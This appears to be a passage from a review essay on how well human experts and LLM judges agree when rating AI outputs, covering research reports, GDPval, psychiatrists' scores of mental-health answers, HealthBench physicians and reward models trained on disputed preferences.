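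That was the first of three settings, with questions assigned at random. In the second, the four computer scientists each judged reports on five questions in or near their own area. Before ranking the reports, they flagged irrelevant passages, rated how much of the expected answer each report covered, and checked the citations behind five to eight central claims. These steps brought the time to 90 minutes per set. In the third, each of the five experts wrote five questions, ideally from their past or current research, and judged the resulting reports in the same way. The second setting produced 60 pairs and the third 75.

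### Ranking systems and judging single reports

The LLM judge was better at ranking the six systems than at judging individual reports. Hwang and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The judge's ranking of systems correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.40, and its verdicts on individual reports correlated with theirs at 0.25. On pairs where the experts agreed with each other, the correlations were 0.60 and 0.36.

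Most of the disagreement between the judge's ranking and the experts' came from one system, the research assistant Elicit, which the judge placed second and the experts fifth. Without it, the correlation between the rankings rose to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the pairs where experts agreed. This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because removing the system they most disagreed about was bound to raise the correlation, and the remaining five systems form only ten pairs. Hwang and colleagues suspect that they contributed to Elicit's low marks by converting all the reports to a common format that may not have suited it.

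Averaging is enough to explain why rankings are steadier than single verdicts. Each pair of systems had about 40 comparisons. If a judge prefers the better system's report only 60% of the time, that system will still win a majority of 40 independent comparisons about 87% of the time. So a ranking can be mostly right even when individual verdicts are only slightly better than chance. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, though, and the judge's high scores for Elicit may reflect one.

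The researchers conclude that overall preferences are suitable for ranking systems, as on a leaderboard, but not for assessing single reports. Someone deciding whether to rely on a particular report gets no benefit from the other 39 comparisons.

### Experts on their own questions

Hwang and colleagues found that the LLM judge matched experts' overall preferences on 65.0% of pairs when the questions were near the experts' field, but on only 57.3% when the experts had written the questions themselves, from their own research. They infer that the judge can stand in for a general researcher but not for a specialist.

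This comparison is weak evidence for the inference, though the inference may be right. With 60 pairs in one setting and 75 in the other, a gap of 7.7 points could easily be chance. The questions also differed, a fifth expert joined, and another system replaced Elicit. The gap reversed for the relevance of passages, where the judge agreed with the specialists more (54.7% against 43.3%).

In a more convincing follow-up, the experts went back to 151 cases in which they and the judge had disagreed about relevance, and read any reasons the judge had given. They could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time, both on their own questions and on questions near their field. Otherwise, they tended to switch on questions near their field, but more often called the difference subjective on their own questions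 (p = 0.004). This fits the idea that specialists are harder to persuade, although all the cases came from 20 reports and a handful of people.

These results don't show whether two specialists would agree, because each specialist judged only their own questions. They might not, since the experts seemed to value different qualities. One expert's rankings followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's depended much more on whether the citations supported the claims. Each expert judged only about 30 pairs this way, so these profiles are rough, but they resemble what Xu and colleagues found in the written justifications.

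### What a wider gap in quality does

Hwang and colleagues also recalculated agreement for smaller groups of systems, using judgments they had already collected:

| Systems compared | Experts with each other | LLM judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
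| One strong, one weak | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The experts, the instructions and the treatment of ties are the same in every row. Agreement between experts was about 18 percentage points higher when a strong system faced a weak one than when it faced a close rival. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because the researchers used the same experts' rankings to decide which systems were strong and weak, and a system can look weak partly because the experts happened to agree about it. All the percentages are also imprecise, because each pair of systems met about 40 times.

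The right-hand column shows the judge's agreement with experts nearly doubling without any improvement to the judge. A benchmark developer who validates an LLM judge on a mixture of excellent and terrible systems will get a high agreement figure, but that figure is a poor guide to how well the judge will compare two good systems.

The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks. Hwang and colleagues collected the rates that other developers had published for preference comparisons of long reports:

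| Benchmark | Systems | Experts with each other | LLM judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearchGym | 7 | kappa 0.87 | kappa 0.72 |

The number of systems doesn't explain the differences in agreement, since DeepResearchGym had the most systems and apparently the highest agreement. Gaps in quality and the rules on ties might explain them, but the collected figures include neither. Lv and colleagues' experts, who weren't allowed ties, agreed on 71% of pairs even though the researchers had deliberately paired the best reports. The table therefore doesn't show that ResearchQA's experts were better judges than ScholarQA-CS2's.

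### Work from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses expert comparison to evaluate AI models on paid work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned real pieces of their work into tasks, which call for slide decks, spreadsheets and design files as well as text. For 220 of these tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared AI models' work with a human professional's. The files carried no labels, but their contents sometimes revealed the source, as when Grok's work included its own name.

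Each comparison took more than an hour. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader that OpenAI trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time. The models varied a lot in strength. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's in 12.5% of comparisons and GPT-5's in 39.0%, so the 71% probably covers some easy decisions and many close ones.

The experts judged structure, style, formatting and appearance as well as correctness. Among the models, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so an expert's choice between them could depend on which quality mattered more to that expert.

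Patwardhan and colleagues then took a sample of the cases that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how bad its work was. In 23% of the ratings, the second expert thought the model's work was better than the professional's. In about 29%, the expert called it bad or catastrophic. In the remaining half or so, the expert called it acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and a different expert might most easily have preferred the model's work in these cases. The 23% could be an underestimate, because the wording of the options seems to have revealed the first expert's vote to the second.

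Review time also matters for RLHF, which relies on judging work being much easier than doing it. An expert's first review of a GDPval task took 109 minutes on average, over a quarter of the 404 minutes a professional took to do the task. People who compare short chatbot answers get through many pairs in the time one such review takes.

### Two studies with high agreement

Experts have sometimes agreed much more closely on long text. In *SURVEYFORGE* (2025), Yan, Feng and colleagues had 20 experts compare survey papers written by two systems, SurveyForge and the earlier AutoSurvey. Survey papers review a whole academic field and run to tens of thousands of words. Kappa between the experts was 0.79 for the outlines and 0.71 for the content, far above any value in Hwang and colleagues' study.

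SurveyForge won 70% of the comparisons on content. If it had had the same 70% chance of winning every pair, two experts would have agreed 58% of the time, as expected by chance, and kappa would have been 0. Kappa was 0.71, so the experts must have largely agreed on which 30% of pairs AutoSurvey won. SurveyForge's higher average quality can't explain that on its own, so the differences within individual pairs must have been easy to see.

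Yan and colleagues' experts may have found it easier to agree for several reasons. Both systems used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and AutoSurvey's outlines had obvious faults, such as repeating a topic or giving a whole subsection to one paper. The experts had all published on the topic they judged, attended a training session, and spent one to three hours on each survey. They also shared a manual that broke outline quality into specific points, including duplicated topics and unbalanced sections, whereas Hwang and colleagues had asked their experts for personal preferences.

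The second study, *LONGCRAFTER* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is about data for training models to answer questions on long documents. Five experts scored 500 items, 100 from each of five datasets. The ICC was 0.87 for response quality and 0.82 for instruction difficulty.

Those values are high, but several features of the task made agreement easier. The documents were long, but the responses were short, averaging between 186 and 726 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) depending on the dataset. The experts could check claims against the document, and they scored four criteria from 0 to 4, with a written description for every score. The datasets also differed widely in quality. An LLM judge's average score for faithfulness to the document ranged from 1.59 for the worst dataset to 3.94 for the best, a spread that would have raised the ICC.

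Yuan and colleagues don't specify which version of the ICC they used, and the choice makes a large difference. If 0.87 is the reliability of the five experts' average, the reliability of a single expert is about 0.57 by the Spearman–Brown formula. If the items had been half as spread out in quality and the experts had made errors of the same size, a single expert's reliability would have fallen to 0.25. Even if 0.87 is the reliability of a single expert, the narrower spread would have lowered it to 0.63.

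Neither study varied training or written criteria, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from them. Training alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Lv and colleagues' trained and supervised raters reached a kappa of only 0.43 on close pairs. There is better evidence that quality gaps affect agreement, because the effect appears within Hwang and colleagues' study, with the same experts and instructions.

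### Researchers judging answers to their own questions

The most qualified judge of a piece of research may be someone who has spent months on the same question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used such judges to assess an AI agent's work on the questions behind two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its earlier inputs. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, received each paper's research question, six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing time for experiments. The original authors then reviewed what the agent wrote as they would a conference submission.

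The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering without trouble, and a hurried reader would have seen hundreds of experiments and a tidy list of robustness checks. The faults were in the reasoning and the choice of evidence. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". In the other project, the reviewer objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied.

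The human experts differed from the AI reviewers more in how serious they thought the faults were than in which faults they found. The AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults but listed them among numerous minor complaints, and the agents treated all the complaints as about equally serious. The agents' own reviewer mostly returned a "weak reject", and one outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts.

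This kind of judging requires people who already know the question thoroughly and can spend days on the review, so Kirgis and colleagues could cover only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred solutions, and were co-authors of the study, but the papers were weak enough that the verdicts are probably right anyway. Each paper received only one expert review, so we can't tell from this study whether two such experts would agree. Kirgis and colleagues did disagree about whether the agents had failed through lack of creativity, poor judgment or getting stuck on an early idea.

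Ordinary peer review provides better evidence on agreement, because more of the decisions are close. In experiments in 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. Those two figures are consistent if each committee accepted roughly one paper in four. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would have agreed 62.5% of the time, so their 75% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.33, even though each decision already combined the views of several researchers.

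## Doctors judging medical and mental health answers

Two doctors who check an AI model's answer against the same written criterion agree about three quarters of the time. Psychiatrists who score broader qualities, such as empathy or the risk of harm, agree much less. Agreement ought to be easier to reach in medicine, since doctors share a training and work from published guidelines. Developers hire doctors to judge whether a model's advice is safe.

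### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. Each message carried one of ten risks, such as encouraging suicidal thoughts, going along with a delusion or punishing ADHD behaviour. The messages also varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it.

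The raters scored each of the 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight scales, two for harm and six for quality. Each score on a scale had a written description. Before starting, the raters spent 90 minutes going through the scales, scoring practice answers and discussing their differences. They then worked alone, without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Factor | ICC for one rater | ICC for the average of three |
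|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 |

All the single-rater figures are below 0.40, which is poor by a common guideline. Correctness comes closest of the factors to having a checkable answer, but the raters agreed on it no better than on empathy.

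Some of this comes from how agreement was measured and which answers were rated. Jafari and colleagues used the absolute-agreement version of the ICC, which counts it as disagreement when one rater is stricter than another. Most of the answers were also fairly good, which lowers the ICC. The raters' average harm scores ran from 3.9 to 4.8, where 5 means no harm.

### A disagreement about disclaimers

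The boundaries score covers how clearly an answer explains the AI's role and limits, and whether it says when to seek professional help. Raters A and B averaged 3.82 and 3.54, while Rater C averaged 2.13. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%).

In an interview afterwards, Rater C said that to score high, an answer had to remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Hardly any answers did. Rater A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values.

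The wording of the scale may have caused much of the disagreement. A score of 2 means the answer has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A score of 4 means it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. An answer that recommends a psychiatrist, doesn't overstep and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Rater C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and Rater A on the referral. If the researchers had asked separately whether the answer said it came from an AI and whether it recommended professional help, the raters would probably have agreed on both questions and differed only over how much a disclaimer matters.

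Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, meaning that the raters agreed less than chance would predict. Alpha can be negative simply because one rater scores consistently lower than the others, so it doesn't establish Jafari and colleagues' interpretation that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. For example, if two raters gave every answer a 4 and a third gave every answer a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, although nobody had ranked any answer above another. Rater C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that Rater A scored 4, as the researchers point out, but also to 89% of the remaining answers, so Rater C's scores varied little with Rater A's. The boundaries result therefore mostly reflects how Rater C interpreted the scale.

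Rater C's harm scores were unusual too, but the paper is inconsistent about what they mean. In one passage, it treats higher scores as more harm and concludes from Rater C's averages of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood that this rater found the answers both the most dangerous and the least helpful. In the appendix, 5 means no harm. The appendix is almost certainly right, because the paper averages each rater's harm and quality scores together to find who was strictest, which makes sense only if 5 is good on every scale. So Rater C considered the answers safer than the other two raters did, but also colder and less open about coming from an AI.

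### Suicide, self-harm and ADHD

Jafari and colleagues looked for the topics that divided the raters most by measuring the average distance between each answer's scores and their mean. For example, two scores of 4 and one of 5 give a deviation of 0.44.

| Risk in the message | Average deviation |
|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Self-harm without suicidal intent | 0.566 |
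| Delusions | 0.564 |
| Hopelessness | 0.495 |
| Avoidance from anxiety | 0.492 |
| Substance use | 0.482 |
| Obsessive behaviour | 0.475 |
| Distorted body image | 0.469 |
| ADHD behaviour | 0.461 |

The raters disagreed slightly more about hallucinations than about suicide and self-harm, although the paper's abstract says suicide and self-harm divided them most. The gap between suicide and ADHD was 0.137 points (95% interval 0.024 to 0.256, p = 0.022), which is small on a five-point scale. It is also one of 45 gaps that the researchers could have tested. Even if the topics didn't differ, about one of those comparisons would be expected to give a p-value that low.

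The pattern across all ten topics is more convincing than that one comparison. The four topics involving suicide, self-harm or psychosis all had deviations above 0.56, and the other six were all below 0.5. Seven of the ten answers that divided the raters most were about suicide or self-harm. Disagreement was less consistently related to the severity of the message. It was highest for severe cases (0.552), but slightly higher for mild ones (0.512) than for moderate ones (0.497).

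Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how firmly an AI should direct someone in danger. This would explain why psychiatrists disagree more on suicide than on ADHD, even though the guidance on suicide is more prescriptive.

### Three outlooks from three people

From interviews of 45 to 60 minutes each, Jafari and colleagues identified a different clinical outlook for each rater. Rater A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and mostly passed those that couldn't. Rater B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat and never try again. Rater C stressed culture and circumstances, and thought the AI should state its limits openly because it can't determine how isolated users are or whom they could turn to.

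All three positions are reasonable, and they fit some of the scores. Rater A, who mainly looked for harm, gave the highest scores overall, as one would expect. But the study can't establish the researchers' conclusion that the disagreement comes from these outlooks rather than from measurement error. Each rater scored each answer only once, so we don't know how consistent their scores would be if they repeated the task. The interviews came after the scoring, and people can easily find principled reasons for what they have already done. Because only one rater held each outlook, the study also can't distinguish a clinical philosophy from a personal habit.

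Jafari and colleagues infer that the raters formed an overall impression and let it guide the separate scores. Across the raters, severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, so they were nearly the same score in practice. Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.901, although warmth and disclaimers have little to do with each other.

Clinicians on other panels have also struggled to agree. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians assessed chatbots' conversations with adolescents and still disagreed after two calibration sessions. They found it hard to balance asking about risk early against introducing worries that the teenager hadn't raised. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) examined clinicians' ratings of how chatbots handled users who might be suicidal. Of the 229 disagreements, 27.5% were between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm",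 the most common pairing. This may be partly because clinicians used those two labels often, but the labels are not neighbouring points on a scale.

### What an average of psychiatrists measures

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to add more of them. With a pooled ICC of 0.269, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.525 for the average of three raters. Reaching 0.8 would take about 11 raters, or 42 for boundaries alone.

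Eleven raters are probably too few even for a typical factor. The pooled figure is higher than the mean of the eight separate figures, 0.21, probably because pooling counts it as agreement when all the raters score one factor higher than another, such as relevance above boundaries. Using 0.21, the formula gives about 15 raters.

Jafari and colleagues object to averaging experts' ratings because the result can be a judgment that no expert made. If Rater A gives an answer 4 for boundaries and Rater C gives it 2, the average is 3. On their scale, a 3 describes an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive, which neither rater thought. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), Jafari argues that the problem remains with 3, 10 or 1,000 experts, "You end up steering your model toward no one's ideal at all." The researchers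 also polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, whose ratings of safety, empathy and correctness were almost evenly split. One eccentric rater is unlikely to explain such an even split in a group that large. But Stanford HAI doesn't give the questions or the counts, so readers can't tell whether the psychiatrists held opposite views or found the answers borderline.

The objection and the Spearman–Brown result can both be right. A second panel of 11 similar psychiatrists would give roughly the same averages, but those averages could still differ from every individual psychiatrist's opinion.

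How much that matters depends on whether the raters want incompatible things. Raters A and C may have compatible standards on boundaries. A short reminder that the user is talking to an AI would satisfy Rater C without violating Rater A's standard. Training on their average score would favour answers that include the reminder, which both could accept. Rater B's concern is harder to reconcile, because repeated disclaimers may make an answer feel cold. When standards conflict like this, averaging the scores settles a clinical question without anyone having decided it. Jafari and colleagues would rather store each score with the rater's declared outlook, so that the developers of a crisis line, for example, could give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits it.

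### One criterion at a time

Doctors have a narrower task in HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI. They read a conversation about health, the model's reply and a single criterion, then record whether the reply meets it. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 doctors. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. About 94% of the cases had exactly two doctors, and the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

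Raw agreement was therefore about 77.5%, but much of that would be expected by chance. The doctors marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance agreement was 0.77² + 0.23², or 64.6%, and kappa, which corrects for chance, was roughly 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated what accounts for the variation in the doctors' answers:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Which criterion it was | 15.8% |
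| Which doctor answered | 2.4% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

They treat the last row as noise in the doctors' judgments, but it also contains real differences between cases. Even if the doctors never disagreed, some replies would meet a criterion and others would fail it, and most of that variation would go into the last row. The agreement rate gives a rough estimate of how large these differences are. A kappa of 0.36 means that about 36% of the variation lies between cases. The criteria account for 16 points of that, which leaves about 20 points of differences that the doctors agreed on. So about 60 of the 82 points are disagreement.

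The 2.4% contrasts with the psychiatrists' scores, where one rater was far stricter than another. HealthBench's doctors were about equally lenient, and their disagreements were about particular cases. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual doctors, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. A yes-or-no question gives raters less room to apply their own scale than a score from 1 to 5, and with 186 doctors, no single one can affect the result much.

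### Which answers divide doctors

Borgohain and Mariathas found most disagreement on replies of middling quality, and much less on those that nearly every doctor passed. This is partly because they measured quality by the share of doctors who passed a reply, and a reply that doctors disagree on can't have a share near zero or one. When they left the judgments on the case in question out of the quality measure, the pattern remained but explained only 3.0% of the variation in disagreement, down from 8.3%.

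Their most useful result concerns missing information. In a separate exercise, doctors had sorted some of HealthBench's prompts by type of uncertainty. Some prompts were ambiguously worded or left out facts that the user could have supplied. Others were clear but raised questions that medicine can't settle.

| Type of prompt | Cases | Doctors disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
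| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times higher where information was missing or ambiguous. Genuine medical uncertainty made no visible difference, with an odds ratio of 1.01 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.25). Doctors can agree that the evidence on a treatment is mixed, and also agree on whether a reply admits it. But if the user hasn't mentioned their age or other medicines, each doctor has to guess, and their guesses may differ.

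Rater B in the psychiatric study described having to imagine who would receive an answer in order to score it, and another rater might imagine someone else. Some of the disagreement that Jafari and colleagues attribute to clinical philosophy could therefore come from short messages that didn't say enough about the person.

This is only a correlation, since nobody added the missing facts and measured agreement again. Prompts with missing information may also have criteria that are harder to judge, such as whether the reply asked the right follow-up questions.

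Borgohain and Mariathas stress that the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The figure is small even though the chance of a split roughly doubles, from 13% to 28%, because most cases in both groups still end in agreement. Knowing a case's group therefore does little to predict whether its doctors will disagree. Having only two doctors per case also makes prediction harder, because even if the profession were evenly divided on a reply, two doctors picked at random would agree half the time.

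Nothing else the researchers tried predicted disagreement well. The amount of disagreement did not differ reliably between any two medical specialties. Doctors agreed no more when a case seemed to be in their own field, although the researchers had to guess each doctor's field from the cases that doctor had judged. Doctors disagreed slightly more on criteria that call for a value judgment than on factual ones. A statistical model using the full text of the prompt, reply and criterion predicted disagreement no better than chance.

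### Doctors in Japan and China

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan's health system. Pairs of doctors judged a reply to each consultation, criterion by criterion. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, slightly less often than HealthBench's own doctors, but their kappa was much higher, at 0.512.

The main reason is that the final verdict in the Japanese study was "met" for 48.2% of criteria, so chance agreement was about 50% instead of 65%. The Japanese doctors weren't necessarily better judges. Another difference is that their criteria were written for each consultation, while HealthBench's doctors applied 34 general ones to thousands of replies.

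Each criterion carries points, so disagreements about single criteria affect the total score. The two doctors' totals for the same reply differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is a perfect score. Among the 18 models that Hisada and colleagues tested on the Japanese version, the best averaged 0.627 and the worst 0.285. The average difference between the doctors was therefore about two thirds of the gap between the best and worst models, though much of it cancels out when scores are averaged over 79 consultations.

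Hisada and colleagues also found that the original criteria contained disagreements between doctors. In one conversation, a breastfeeding mother taking the antidepressant sertraline asks how to feel less groggy. The criteria deducted 10 points for recommending a change to the dosing schedule without telling her to consult her psychiatrist first, but awarded 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose. The researchers attribute the contradiction to the fact that several doctors wrote criteria and nobody reconciled them. Even if two raters agreed on whether a reply met each of these criteria, the score would still reflect the disagreement between the doctors who wrote them.

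The largest comparison is in *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 yes-or-no criteria per case. A group of 90 mostly junior doctors and a separate group of 45 more senior ones judged the same replies from 11 models, making 82,500 decisions per group. Agreement between the groups was measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to criteria met and not met, and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the model. Both groups marked a little over half the criteria as met, so macro-F1 is close to raw agreement here, and the range corresponds to a kappa of very roughly 0.4 to 0.7.

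Zheng and colleagues also found that many of the cases with the lowest agreement were plausible replies that left something important implicit, such as when to go to hospital, who shouldn't take a drug or what follow-up was needed. One doctor gives credit for what the reply seems to imply, while another wants it stated. This supports the finding that borderline replies divide doctors. It comes from reading the replies, so it avoids the circularity in the HealthBench analysis.

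### Compared with ordinary diagnosis

Doctors also disagree when diagnosing patients. Borgohain and Mariathas cite the field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, which measured how consistently clinicians diagnosed the same people. Of 23 diagnoses, the most reliable had kappas between 0.60 and 0.79, while major depression had only 0.28, despite a structured list of symptoms. Pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall but only 48% on atypia, abnormal cells classed between benign tissue and cancer.

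HealthBench's 0.36 and the Japanese study's 0.512 are within the range for psychiatric diagnoses, so doctors judging AI models' answers don't seem unusually inconsistent. The comparison is loose, because making a diagnosis is a different task from checking a reply. The psychiatrists' ICCs look low even compared with similar work. Borgohain and Mariathas note an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians in MedHELM, another set of medical tests for AI models, against 0.269 for the three psychiatrists.

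A diagnosing clinician also has much more information, including the patient's history and manner, and can ask another question. The psychiatrists had only one message and one answer, with no later outcome to check their judgments against. Rater B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Even the fuller information doesn't help much in predicting suicide. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians did only slightly better than chance.

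Some of the disagreement in diagnosis arises because individual doctors are inconsistent. Pathologists who looked at the same atypia slide twice repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas think similar inconsistency could account for much of the disagreement on HealthBench, but no doctor there judged the same case twice.

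## Why raters disagree: mistakes, taste, unclear tasks and unstable opinions

Raters often choose differently when asked the same question again, so some of the disagreement between raters can't come from differences in taste. It is uncertain how much, because researchers can't separate unreliable answers from real differences between raters using a single round of votes. They have tried to identify the causes by looking for likely reasons in disputed pairs and by asking the same rater again.

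### Reading the disputed pairs

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets that developers use to train reward models. In MultiPref, raters chose between two responses and said whether their choice was much or only slightly better. In HelpSteer2, raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the difference between the scores as a preference. Most of the requests came from real users.

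| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences both ways | 11% | 15% |

Preferences counted as diverging if raters favoured different responses and at least one rater's preference was more than slight. The weighted kappa gives large disagreements more weight than small ones.

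Even a little individual dissent can produce this many split pairs. If four raters each went against a shared view 10% of the time, they would split on 34% of pairs. Three such raters would split on 27%. Some of the gap between the two datasets may therefore come from their different numbers of raters.

To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then coded another 50 pairs from each dataset to check that they could apply the list consistently.

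| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

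The columns add up to about 160% because raters can disagree about a pair of responses for several reasons. Length was the most common reason. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Raters with the same tastes can also disagree when the task is unclear. When two models were told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one described itself as a robust database, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

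Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. Over 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. A minority involved errors, meaning flaws in the responses, such as invented facts, that some raters missed or forgave. No category covers raters who misread a response or clicked the wrong button.

That omission weakens the conclusion, because a coder can't detect a careless click by reading the two responses. Almost any two responses differ in length or layout, so the coder can usually find a sensible reason for the disagreement anyway. The researchers coded only disputed pairs. If pairs that raters agreed on differ in length just as often, length explains much less of the disagreement than it appears to in the table. The coders also agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and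 0.58 for HelpSteer2. The list is a good guide to what people could reasonably disagree about, but weaker evidence of why these raters disagreed.

### Reward models and disputed pairs

Whatever the cause of the disagreement, a developer may want a reward model to be less decisive about responses that divide people. But developers often train on the majority choice, which treats a three-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models this way and others on every individual vote, then tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

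Neither approach worked well. The researchers found that standard reward models generally treated disputed pairs much like agreed ones. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when they agreed on a tie. The average gap was 1.22 points on disputed pairs and rose to 1.34 on pairs with strong preferences in both directions, where a cautious model would have made it smaller. LLM judges also treated disputed pairs much like agreed ones. On MultiPref, a widely used judging prompt named a winner for 73.1% of the pairs with an agreed preference and 73.8% of the disputed ones.

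Zhang and colleagues then tried distributional reward models, which predict a range of opinions about a response instead of one score. One version gives each response an average score μ and a spread σ. Training adjusts these numbers until the predicted mix of ties, slight preferences and strong preferences matches the raters' votes. To find disputed pairs, the researchers calculated

|μA − μB| − λ(σA + σB)

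where λ sets how much weight the spread gets. A low value means that the averages are close, the predicted opinions are widely spread, or both. Another version, for HelpSteer2 only, predicts what share of raters will give each score from 1 to 5.

They measured success with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair as more contested than a randomly chosen undisputed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

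| Reward model | MultiPref: choices predicted | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: choices predicted | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, majority choice | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Average and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Shares of the five scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional models raised AUROC by about 0.16, with little or no loss in predicting raters' choices. On MultiPref, about a quarter of that gain only brought the model up to chance. Its AUROC of 0.615 means it still puts nearly four in ten such comparisons in the wrong order, so it isn't a reliable test of whether a particular pair is contested.

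It can still help researchers decide what to inspect. Zhang and colleagues used the five-score model to pick the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge. For 21 of these prompts, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. If a developer wants a model to refuse in such cases, the model would score lower for refusing as intended.

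### Opinions formed on the spot

People answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same policy questions at different times. For many people and many issues, the correlation was close to zero. Converse called answers with no real opinion behind them non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the results change sharply when a survey offers "don't know" as an option.

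A constructed preference is a real judgment that the person forms when asked. Someone may choose A over B and then give B the higher score, or react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. The political scientist John Zaller proposed that people hold many considerations about an issue and base their answer on whichever ones come to mind. On another day they may think of others and answer differently.

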